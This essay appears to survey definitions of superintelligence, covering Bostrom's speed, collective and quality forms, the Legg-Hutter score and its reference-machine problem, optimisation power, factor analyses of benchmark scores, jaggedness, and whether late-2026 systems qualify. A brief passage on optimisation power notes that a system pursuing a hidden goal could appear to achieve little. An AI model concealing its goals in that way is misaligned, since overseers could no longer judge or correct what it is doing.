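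Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", a definition Pablo quotes from the book in *Speed superintelligence*. One example would be a digital copy of a human brain running on fast enough hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the third form as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, compares this qualitative difference to the one between people and other animals.

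These forms have different comparators, since a speed superintelligence has to outpace a typical person, while a collective one has to outperform every existing cognitive system. It is also unclear whether every speed superintelligence meets Bostrom's general definition. A very fast copy of an average person would finish an exam in moments but, without time to study, would get an average mark. It would greatly outperform humans only if performance includes speed.

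Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. Someone who counts speed as intelligence would therefore disagree with him about whether a fast copy of an ordinary mind is more intelligent than the original, even if they agreed about everything the copy can do.

Bostrom justified treating the three forms together by what each could eventually achieve. He distinguished direct reach, what a system can do now, from indirect reach, which includes what it could do with the help of any systems it managed to build. The forms differ in direct reach because many minds are best at work they can divide up, while a fast mind is best at work that must be done in sequence. But he argued that their indirect reach is the same, since any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the others.

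Wilks (2019) found this conclusion odd in the case of speed. It does seem to assume that extra time can make up for missing ability. That is plausible for a mind that can already do AI research, since it could fit centuries of work into a year. It is less plausible for an average mind, and nobody would expect a chimpanzee to discover algebra just by thinking faster.

*Superintelligence 5* describes the forms more simply, as ways of being better at something. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. One person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner. The guide also suggests that a fast mind could do almost anything a comparable group could do, without the overhead of communication. If so, the collective form is mainly a way to get the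 benefits of the other two.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence. The paper uses "AGI" for a system much more general than any human, so its argument doesn't show that a system with roughly human-level ability is already superintelligent. But if a definition counts speed and numbers, a company could turn a human-level system into a speed superintelligence by running it on faster chips, without making it better at any kind of problem.

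Whether one word should cover all three forms depends on what people use it to claim. The prediction that superintelligence would put most accountants out of work could be true of any of the forms. But the prediction that it would invent things no human could understand is about quality, and evidence about fast chips or large numbers of copies would do little to support it. Unlike Carnap's two kinds of probability, Bostrom's forms do fall under a broader concept, a system that greatly outperforms humans. Still, someone whose claim relies on only one form has good reason to name that form.

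### Three test cases

Stockfish, a modern chess engine, is an easy case. It beats every human at chess by a wide margin and can do nothing else. Good, Bostrom, Ngo, and Genewein and colleagues would all deny that it is superintelligent, because it outperforms humans in too few domains. Chalmers doesn't list domains but would presumably agree, since chess is a poor measure of overall intelligence. Morris and colleagues call it "Superhuman Narrow AI", which is their highest performance level but is not ASI. However, even Stockfish is superhuman at chess only in comparison with people who play without tools, since a person who could consult Stockfish during the game would play as well as it does.

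A large company is harder to classify. It can design an airliner, which no individual could do, and it employs experts in hundreds of fields. Good's definition excludes it because it isn't a machine, and Bostrom excluded groups of people in 1998 because he didn't regard them as intellects. In the grid, systems that rely on people to do the work, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, are at Level 0, "No AI". None of these reasons concerns what the company can do. If it gradually replaced its staff with AI agents, the reasons might no longer apply even though it still designed the same airliners.

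A company has weaknesses that an individual lacks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. Target can respond only as fast as the nearest employee, because any cleverness the company contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier. If enough tasks on a list needed quick reactions, the company would do worse than a single person.

A definition that compares a system with a group of people gives a better reason not to count a company as an ASI. Genewein and colleagues mention large corporations as an example of the size of group an ASI must outperform, and a company can't outperform itself. Replacing the staff with equally good AI agents wouldn't make the company an ASI either, because it would only match its earlier performance.

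Suppose someone makes a million digital copies of one competent engineer, each thinking a hundred times as fast as the original. On Bostrom's account, each copy is a speed superintelligence, and together they might be a collective one. Chalmers wouldn't count their speed. He treated emulated brains on faster hardware or in large clusters as something that might speed up the creation of AI+. On the grid, the copies would start low. An engineer who speaks no Russian is far below the median Russian translator, and would likewise be far below the median surgeon or contract lawyer. But each copy could fit a hundred years of study into one calendar year, and different copies could learn different professions.

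By a rough calculation, the copies would do 100 million person-years of work in one year. If the "tens of thousands" of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition means 50,000, their ten years come to 500,000 person-years, so the copies would do 200 times as much work in a tenth of the time. The eight billion people in Ngo's definition would do eight billion person-years in a year, 80 times as much as the copies. If only the amount of work mattered, the copies would outperform the experts by a wide margin but fall well short of Ngo's group.

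The amount of work isn't all that matters, and Ngo's bar is probably lower than this makes it look. Eight billion people can't all work on one proof, and they would do best to hand most tasks to a small team. But a million minds that started out identical might all overlook the same thing. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the difficulty of organising so many people, while others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The copies might gain a great deal by coordinating better than human scientists do if Goetz was right, but less if the others were, because the remaining problems would still be hard.

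## Definitions by a general measure of intelligence

A definition that compares an AI system with people must specify which domains and which people to use. Some researchers have tried to avoid both choices by writing a formula for intelligence in general. If such a formula worked, superintelligence could be defined as a range on its scale, just as "hot enough to melt iron" is a range of temperatures.

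### The Legg-Hutter score

The best-known formula, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is based on the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well it is doing. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns from the results will eventually change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any task or test fits this framework.

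An agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses would almost certainly have very high complexity, because a program that prints them has to contain more or less the whole list.

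Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, using 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

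The weights can matter as much as the agents' performance. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent X can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent Y can expect 0.5 and 1.0. X scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475, and Y scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.375. X is more intelligent on this measure, although Y has the higher total expected reward.

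A specialist scores badly on a general measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

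AIXI, an agent Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the same weights as in the score. It adjusts those weights as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter call it "a super intelligent agent". Nobody could build AIXI, because its calculations would never finish.

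### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a task that takes one line in one language may take a hundred in another. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and determines what each string of bits means.

Another reference machine might swap the two complexities in the example, giving the first environment 3 bits and the second 1. X would then score 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125, and Y would score 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.5625. Y now scores higher, although neither agent behaves any differently.

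Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit. Any reference machine can run programs written for any other by using a compiler, which translates between them. Changing machines therefore changes a complexity by no more than the length of a compiler, however complex the thing being described. That limit is useful for judging whether a file needs a million bits or a billion, but much less useful here, because each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The swap changed each complexity by only two bits, but it changed each weight by a factor of four, and ten bits would have changed it by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

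Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes on some reference machine. On another machine, AIXI scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. Hutter had helped to invent the score, but he and Leike concluded that it is "entirely subjective".

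The proof about AIXI constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. An AIXI designed for the new machine would avoid the trap, so each reference machine has its own AIXI. Anyone who hopes to repair the concept of superintelligence by measuring how close a system comes to the theoretical maximum would have to specify which reference machine defines that maximum.

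The result also weakens the case that AIXI is the perfect agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had expected AIXI to end up acting optimally in any computable environment, but this is false for some choices of weights. Leike and Hutter explain that if AIXI starts out giving a lot of weight to environments that punish experiments, it may never try the actions that would show it was wrong.

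One reply is that these machines are contrived, and that the score should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting how complicated the reference machine can be, and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to use how easily machines can simulate one another to give each machine a probability. He wanted these probabilities to stay stable as machines simulated other machines, but found that no such probabilities exist.

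Another possibility is to allow only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that people would then have to choose the standard. Judging by their figures, the limit on compiler length would also have to be strict. On one of their rigged machines, AIXI follows an arbitrary policy as long as its expected future reward is more than 1% of the maximum. That machine needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the original one, although a compiler in the other direction would be longer.

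Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that an agent as powerful as AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. This seems right, since the trap works only on an agent that has had no warning. But they add that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, which include every AI system anyone will ever build.

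Their more promising idea is to choose a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how likely an agent is to meet it. A high score would then be good evidence that an agent could cope with real problems. However, somebody would have to decide what the real world is like and how often each kind of problem comes up in it, which is not very different from choosing a list of domains.

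### Approximating the score

Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score. To find an environment's complexity, a researcher would have to try every program shorter than the best known one to see whether it describes the same environment. Some of those programs never finish running, and there is no general method for working out which. Finding a shorter program that works can lower the estimate, but researchers usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

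Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. But if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good defence of an ideal that nobody can measure exactly, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system counts as superintelligent.

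Legg and Veness found a practical way to estimate the score by generating environments as random programs. If a computer picks bits at random until it has a complete program, the chance of getting any particular program halves with each extra bit of length. Simple environments therefore come up more often, roughly as the formula requires, without anyone having to calculate their complexity. Legg and Veness used a programming language with eight basic symbols, discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples.

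With 100,000 rounds to learn in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, four simple learning programs scored higher, and a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest. With less time to learn, the approximation of AIXI did worse relative to the others. Small changes to the language made little difference to the results, although Legg and Veness admitted that they had tried only one language. The experiment shows that the score can rank simple learners sensibly, but it is weak evidence about systems far more capable than people, because the agents had nothing like human abilities.

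Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, applied a related measure to twelve language models, using smaller language models as the reference machines. In the test, a model has to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the first six chemical elements. The difficulty of a sequence depends on the most economical hint, such as "chemical elements", that lets the reference model continue it correctly. The difficulty is the number of bits of information in that hint plus the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model takes. Counting the steps avoids the problem of programs that never finish.

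On the 51 sequences that the main reference model could certify, this measure of difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the models' success rate. The models' estimated abilities also agreed fairly well with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from other benchmarks. Most impressively, a small model could set questions that were too hard for much stronger ones. Above 190 bits, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate of less than one in three. Examiners will need something like this to test systems that are better than any person at the tasks in question.

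But the choice of reference machine still affected the results. With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the reference, the estimated success rate fell to one third at 105 bits for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and at 94 bits for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so Claude was ahead. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the reference, the figures were 97 and 125, so Gemini was ahead. Chance may partly explain this reversal, since Phi-4 certified only 38 sequences, but it is what we would expect from the example with X and Y.

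*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares language models with an ideal predictor of patterns produced by a very simple machine. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million of the machine's valid programs of up to 13 symbols, which let them calculate exactly how an ideal predictor that used this machine's weights would continue a pattern. Some language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 setups that revealed a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the ideal than random typing. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the ideal. Ozelim and Zenil warn against concluding that the models are irrational, because nobody had told the models which machine had produced the patterns. A model could be excellent at predicting the world that people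 write about and still differ greatly from the ideal predictor for this machine.

### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that depends on what an agent achieves. He ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent got. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome would have counted as 3 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

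The number of bits depends on how someone divides up the outcomes and on the preference ordering. Suppose the eight outcomes are dishes on a menu and a diner gets the second-best, which scores 2 bits. If the restaurant lists four versions of each of the six worse dishes, there are 26 outcomes, and the same dinner scores about 3.7 bits. If the diner's tastes changed so that this dish came last, it would score zero.

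Weighting each outcome by how likely it would have been without the agent solves the problem with the menu, since the four versions of a dish would share its original probability. But this requires working out what would have happened by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and thinks finding the right default probabilities is basically the entire problem.

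A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assigns numerical values to outcomes instead, but in one version, adding a terrible outcome that could never happen can reduce an agent's optimisation power almost to zero.

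People discussing *Measuring Optimization Power* online found cases where the number of bits doesn't match intelligence. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account can achieve things that Einstein can't. An AI system that only wants to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss can exert at most about 1 bit, because it already had a half chance of success. This is true even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around a star to power its search for evidence that the coin survived. Most people who worry about superintelligence would worry about that system.

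A task's difficulty can also differ from the optimisation power it takes. One commenter gave the example of filling a file with ten million bits. Only two of the possible files alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. Far more files contain a pleasant song, so writing a song takes fewer bits, though most programmers would find it much harder. Yudkowsky answered that alternating the digits would be hard for a mind that couldn't see the pattern. That is fair, but it means that the number of bits measures how small a target is without measuring how clever an agent must be to hit it.

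Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and did not equate it with optimisation power in a single domain. To turn that definition into a number, someone would have to choose the domains and weight them. One commenter suggested doing this with a simple reference machine, which would bring back the difficulties of the Legg-Hutter score.

### Where "super" begins

Both measures are exact once someone has chosen a reference machine for the Legg-Hutter score, or a set of outcomes and a preference ordering for optimisation power. They also preserve much of what earlier writers meant. Like Good's and Bostrom's definitions, the Legg-Hutter score distinguishes general ability from skill at a single task such as chess. Optimisation power fits Bostrom's fear of a system that reshapes the world to suit its goals. Both equations are simple, though the Legg-Hutter score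 would be hard to explain to a voter.

However, neither formula gives a point at which intelligence becomes superintelligence. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would fall on their scale. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but suspected that in general they might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. If they are right, a machine could outscore every person without being able to do most of what people do. Hernández-Orallo's test has no human level either, since all twelve test-takers were language models. The paper uses "supraintelligence" for questions too hard for the particular model taking the test, and for the weakest model these began at 10 bits.

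Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that they don't use the score literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end, and argue that this makes a precise threshold unnecessary. To define ASI, they go back to comparing it with groups of human experts.

We also can't infer much from a high score about which real tasks an agent can do. An environment whose shortest description takes 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), so even perfect performance in it adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to the score. A realistic simulation of a hospital or a stock market would presumably take far more than 100 bits. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even if only one could run a hospital. Supporters can reply that an agent with a near-perfect score must be so good at learning that it would probably learn to run a hospital too. That is plausible,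 but whether it would learn depends on how much time and information it has.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no information about roads, while Google's driving system already has a great deal. Genewein and colleagues would call the comparison unfair unless AIXI had the same training data. Even then, they accept that a more specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, and they guarantee AIXI's advantage only as the range of tasks becomes very broad. Someone who heard that a system had the highest possible intelligence might get into the car without checking whether the system had any training data about roads.

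Optimisation power is closer to what people fear, since it measures how well an agent achieves its goals. But alignment researchers often don't know an AI system's goals, and they can't count bits of optimisation without a preference ordering. If they guess the ordering wrongly, a system that is successfully pursuing a hidden goal may appear to achieve very little.

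## Whether abilities rise together, and whether current AI qualifies

A single word for general ability is useful only if abilities tend to rise together. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI system beats every expert at mathematics and programming, but hasn't yet tested how well it can deceive people. The evaluator has reason to worry about deception before running the test if systems that excel at some tasks usually excel at others. But if abilities vary independently, the mathematics and programming results are not evidence about deception, and calling the system superintelligent would only encourage the evaluator to guess. The concept's usefulness therefore depends partly on how real AI systems behave, which no definition can settle.

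### One number for many tests

Psychologists faced the same question about people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single variable, general intelligence or g, to explain it. Researchers now measure this pattern by calculating how much of the variation in scores one number per person can account for. With five equally correlated tests, the best single number accounts for 20% of the variation (one test's share) if the correlation is zero, 60% if it is 0.5, and 100% if it is perfect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is typically 40% to 60%. A person's g also helps predict how they will do at school and at work, so it is a fruitful concept even though psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern.

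Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models in 2023 and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They used exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't assume a particular structure in advance, and identified three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variation that the three factors together explained. It correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, which is consistent with a more general ability behind all three.

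Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such an ability in a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified beforehand. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 50% they cite for people. They still declined to call it artificial general intelligence, because they would expect a true AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. Krakauer reports that they preferred the term "achievement", since the models of the time seemed to rely on acquired knowledge and showed little sign of being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

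Newer data show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied exploratory factor analysis to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. A set of tests without images, for example, can't show whether visual perception improves along with other abilities.

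Another possible explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Scores could then correlate without a general factor, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Krakauer checked for this. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, the figure was still 77%. So models that are good for their age at one of these things are usually good for their age at the others.

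The "fall" in Krakauer's title has weaker support. On four of the benchmarks, the general component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. But the last group contains only four models, and Krakauer says that conclusions from such small samples are provisional. With four models and four tests, the figure can't be lower than a third. The newest models may also have been too close to full marks on some tests to tell which was better.

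Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five core scores. Most pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, which he interprets as a sign that general ability masks specialised ones. Much of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. Because the five scores are roughly equally weighted, the remainders for each model must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this effect alone should produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two pairs that still had strong positive correlations are more informative, because they may reflect real clusters of ability. Those pairs were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

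None of these studies shows why the scores rise together. Models might share some underlying capacity that helps with everything, or companies might be training them on similar internet text and aiming at the same well-known benchmarks. The cause matters much more for predicting what a system built differently could do than for ranking today's models, because a pattern that came from shared training data might disappear when the data changed.

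### Epoch's index

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for putting models on one scale, even if they have taken different tests, by estimating the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Epoch AI applies this method to data it keeps up to date to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

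*Messier* (2026) uses a simple equation of this kind for individual tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty β, the probability that the model completes the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 88% of the time when its ability is 2 points higher.

Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability rose in a straight line over time, although their method doesn't use dates. But the method assumes that one number per model is enough. It would produce a ranking even if abilities were largely separate, so the index alone is weak evidence that they are related. *Messier* provides better evidence. It fitted the equation to a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's. How models rank on one set of tasks therefore helps predict how they will rank on another,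 which is the sort of generalisation a fruitful concept should support.

But a score of 150 doesn't mean anything on its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, and contrasts the index with METR's time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete. Individual tests can also depart from the general trend. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and then improvement two to three times as fast as before, but an index based on a coding test called WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code in that test.

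### Jaggedness

A ranking of models doesn't show how any of them compares with people. That comparison varies much more from task to task. A model can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem easier, which AI researchers call jaggedness.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

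The exam also tests consistency. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. To pass a family, a model has to be right across the variations and across repeated tries. By this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Given several chances, all five succeeded in every family, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities but not to have used them reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

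Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% is expected. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also looked for questions that AI would get wrong. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to seem absurd. The exam therefore shows that leading models still fail at some very easy questions, as a distracted person might when counting the mugs, but not how often they fail at easy questions in general.

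Jaggedness also appears in research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how well the company's coding agents do them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Both are skilled computer work at the same company, yet the agents' success at the first would have been a poor guide to their success at the second.

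Those figures don't compare agents with people, so the gap may partly reflect that serving code is harder for everyone. In the same data, the agents' success rates also rose by almost the same amount on shorter and longer tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, though the agents were still worse at the longer tasks.

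### How both findings can be true

Scores can rise together across models even though each passes the human level at a different time. Suppose a company releases three models in turn and tests them on three abilities, with these results:

| Ability | Best human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Programming | 80 | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Counting objects | 99 | 30 | 55 | 80 |

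Each new model scores 25 points higher on every test, so the correlations are perfect and one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet model B beats the best human only at mathematics, and model C still scores far below the best human at counting objects. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it compares each model's score only with the other models' scores on the same test and doesn't use the human column.

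An index like Epoch's has the same limitation. It treats a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it, however easy people find it. If every model does worse at counting mugs than at algebra, one scale may describe the models very well, even though people would rank the tasks differently. *CogGym* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave models published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, and all the models remained far below the human ceiling. The test measures how closely a model's judgments match people's, so a low score need not mean low ability. But the overlap does suggest that models from different companies share weaknesses as well as strengths.

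So a new model that is better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming is probably better at many other things too, and the general factor makes "more capable than GPT-5" a useful description. It gives much less support to "more capable than any human", because a model that beats people at mathematics and programming may not beat them at anything else. This is a problem for the concept of superintelligence, which is usually defined as outperforming people.

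A defender of the concept could reply that jaggedness won't matter for long if models improve quickly enough to pass people at everything within a few years. Models have overtaken people late on some tests before. One example is SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, many of them trick questions. People without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, although only nine of them took the test. The SimpleBench team used to state on its site that this beat every model, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but has since crossed that claim out. If models overcome their other weaknesses too, "superintelligent" might be a misleading description of one decade's systems and a good description of the next decade's. That seems plausible for abilities that have been improving steadily, but less certain for visual perception, since longer reasoning has helped so little with it.

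### Which definitions current systems meet

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers the next day to confirm that all the steps were valid.

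AI has also done impressive work outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that translated 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them.

Even so, the strongest systems of December 2026 don't meet several of the definitions that compare AI with people. Good's, the simplest to apply, requires a machine to far surpass everyone in all intellectual activities, so a system less reliable than a careful person at counting mugs doesn't qualify. Genewein and colleagues require a system to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything, and they describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)" to count even as AGI.

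Ngo's standard also excludes current systems, because it requires a system to beat eight billion people working together for a year on most cognitive tasks. But on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and Alpöge did what mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. Although eight billion people never worked on the problem together, a system that helps to solve it may be close to Ngo's standard in part of mathematics while being nowhere near it in other domains.

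Bostrom's 2014 definition leaves more room for argument because it covers only domains "of interest". Someone could deny that counting mugs is interesting, but visual perception as a whole would be harder to dismiss because people need it to read diagrams and medical scans. AI companies also have an obvious interest in the code that serves their models. The claim that current systems greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest therefore seems too strong.

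Morris and colleagues require a superintelligent system to outperform every human on most tasks. Even a perfect system could presumably only equal a careful person on many of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, as in noughts and crosses. A tester could exclude all tasks on which people score close to 100%, but that would hide the weaknesses the exam found. Excluding those tasks also wouldn't be enough to make current systems qualify. Helping to prove one famous hypothesis doesn't show that a system is better than the best mathematicians at most mathematics, let alone better than the best historians at history.

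Chalmers's definition can't yet be applied, because it needs a scale of intelligence that includes both people and machines. Krakauer's general factor doesn't provide one. Its scale runs from 0 for the weakest of his 19 models to 100 for the strongest, and doesn't include people or the mouse that Chalmers uses to define how far superintelligence must exceed human intelligence.

Current systems have the best claim to being "better than any human" if the phrase is read loosely, to mean that no single person does better across many domains. Nobody alive could match the strongest systems' combined record in mathematics, programming and foreign languages. Someone who means only this by "superintelligent" has good grounds for calling those systems superintelligent now.

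### The dispute over current systems

Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, comes close to using it that way. He argues that the results of late November look more like a description of the present than a forecast. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, he mentions rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computational complexity, which Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart. He also describes a historian who used GPT-6 Astra to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. He claims that the singularity is beginning, which is a weaker claim than that superintelligence has arrived.

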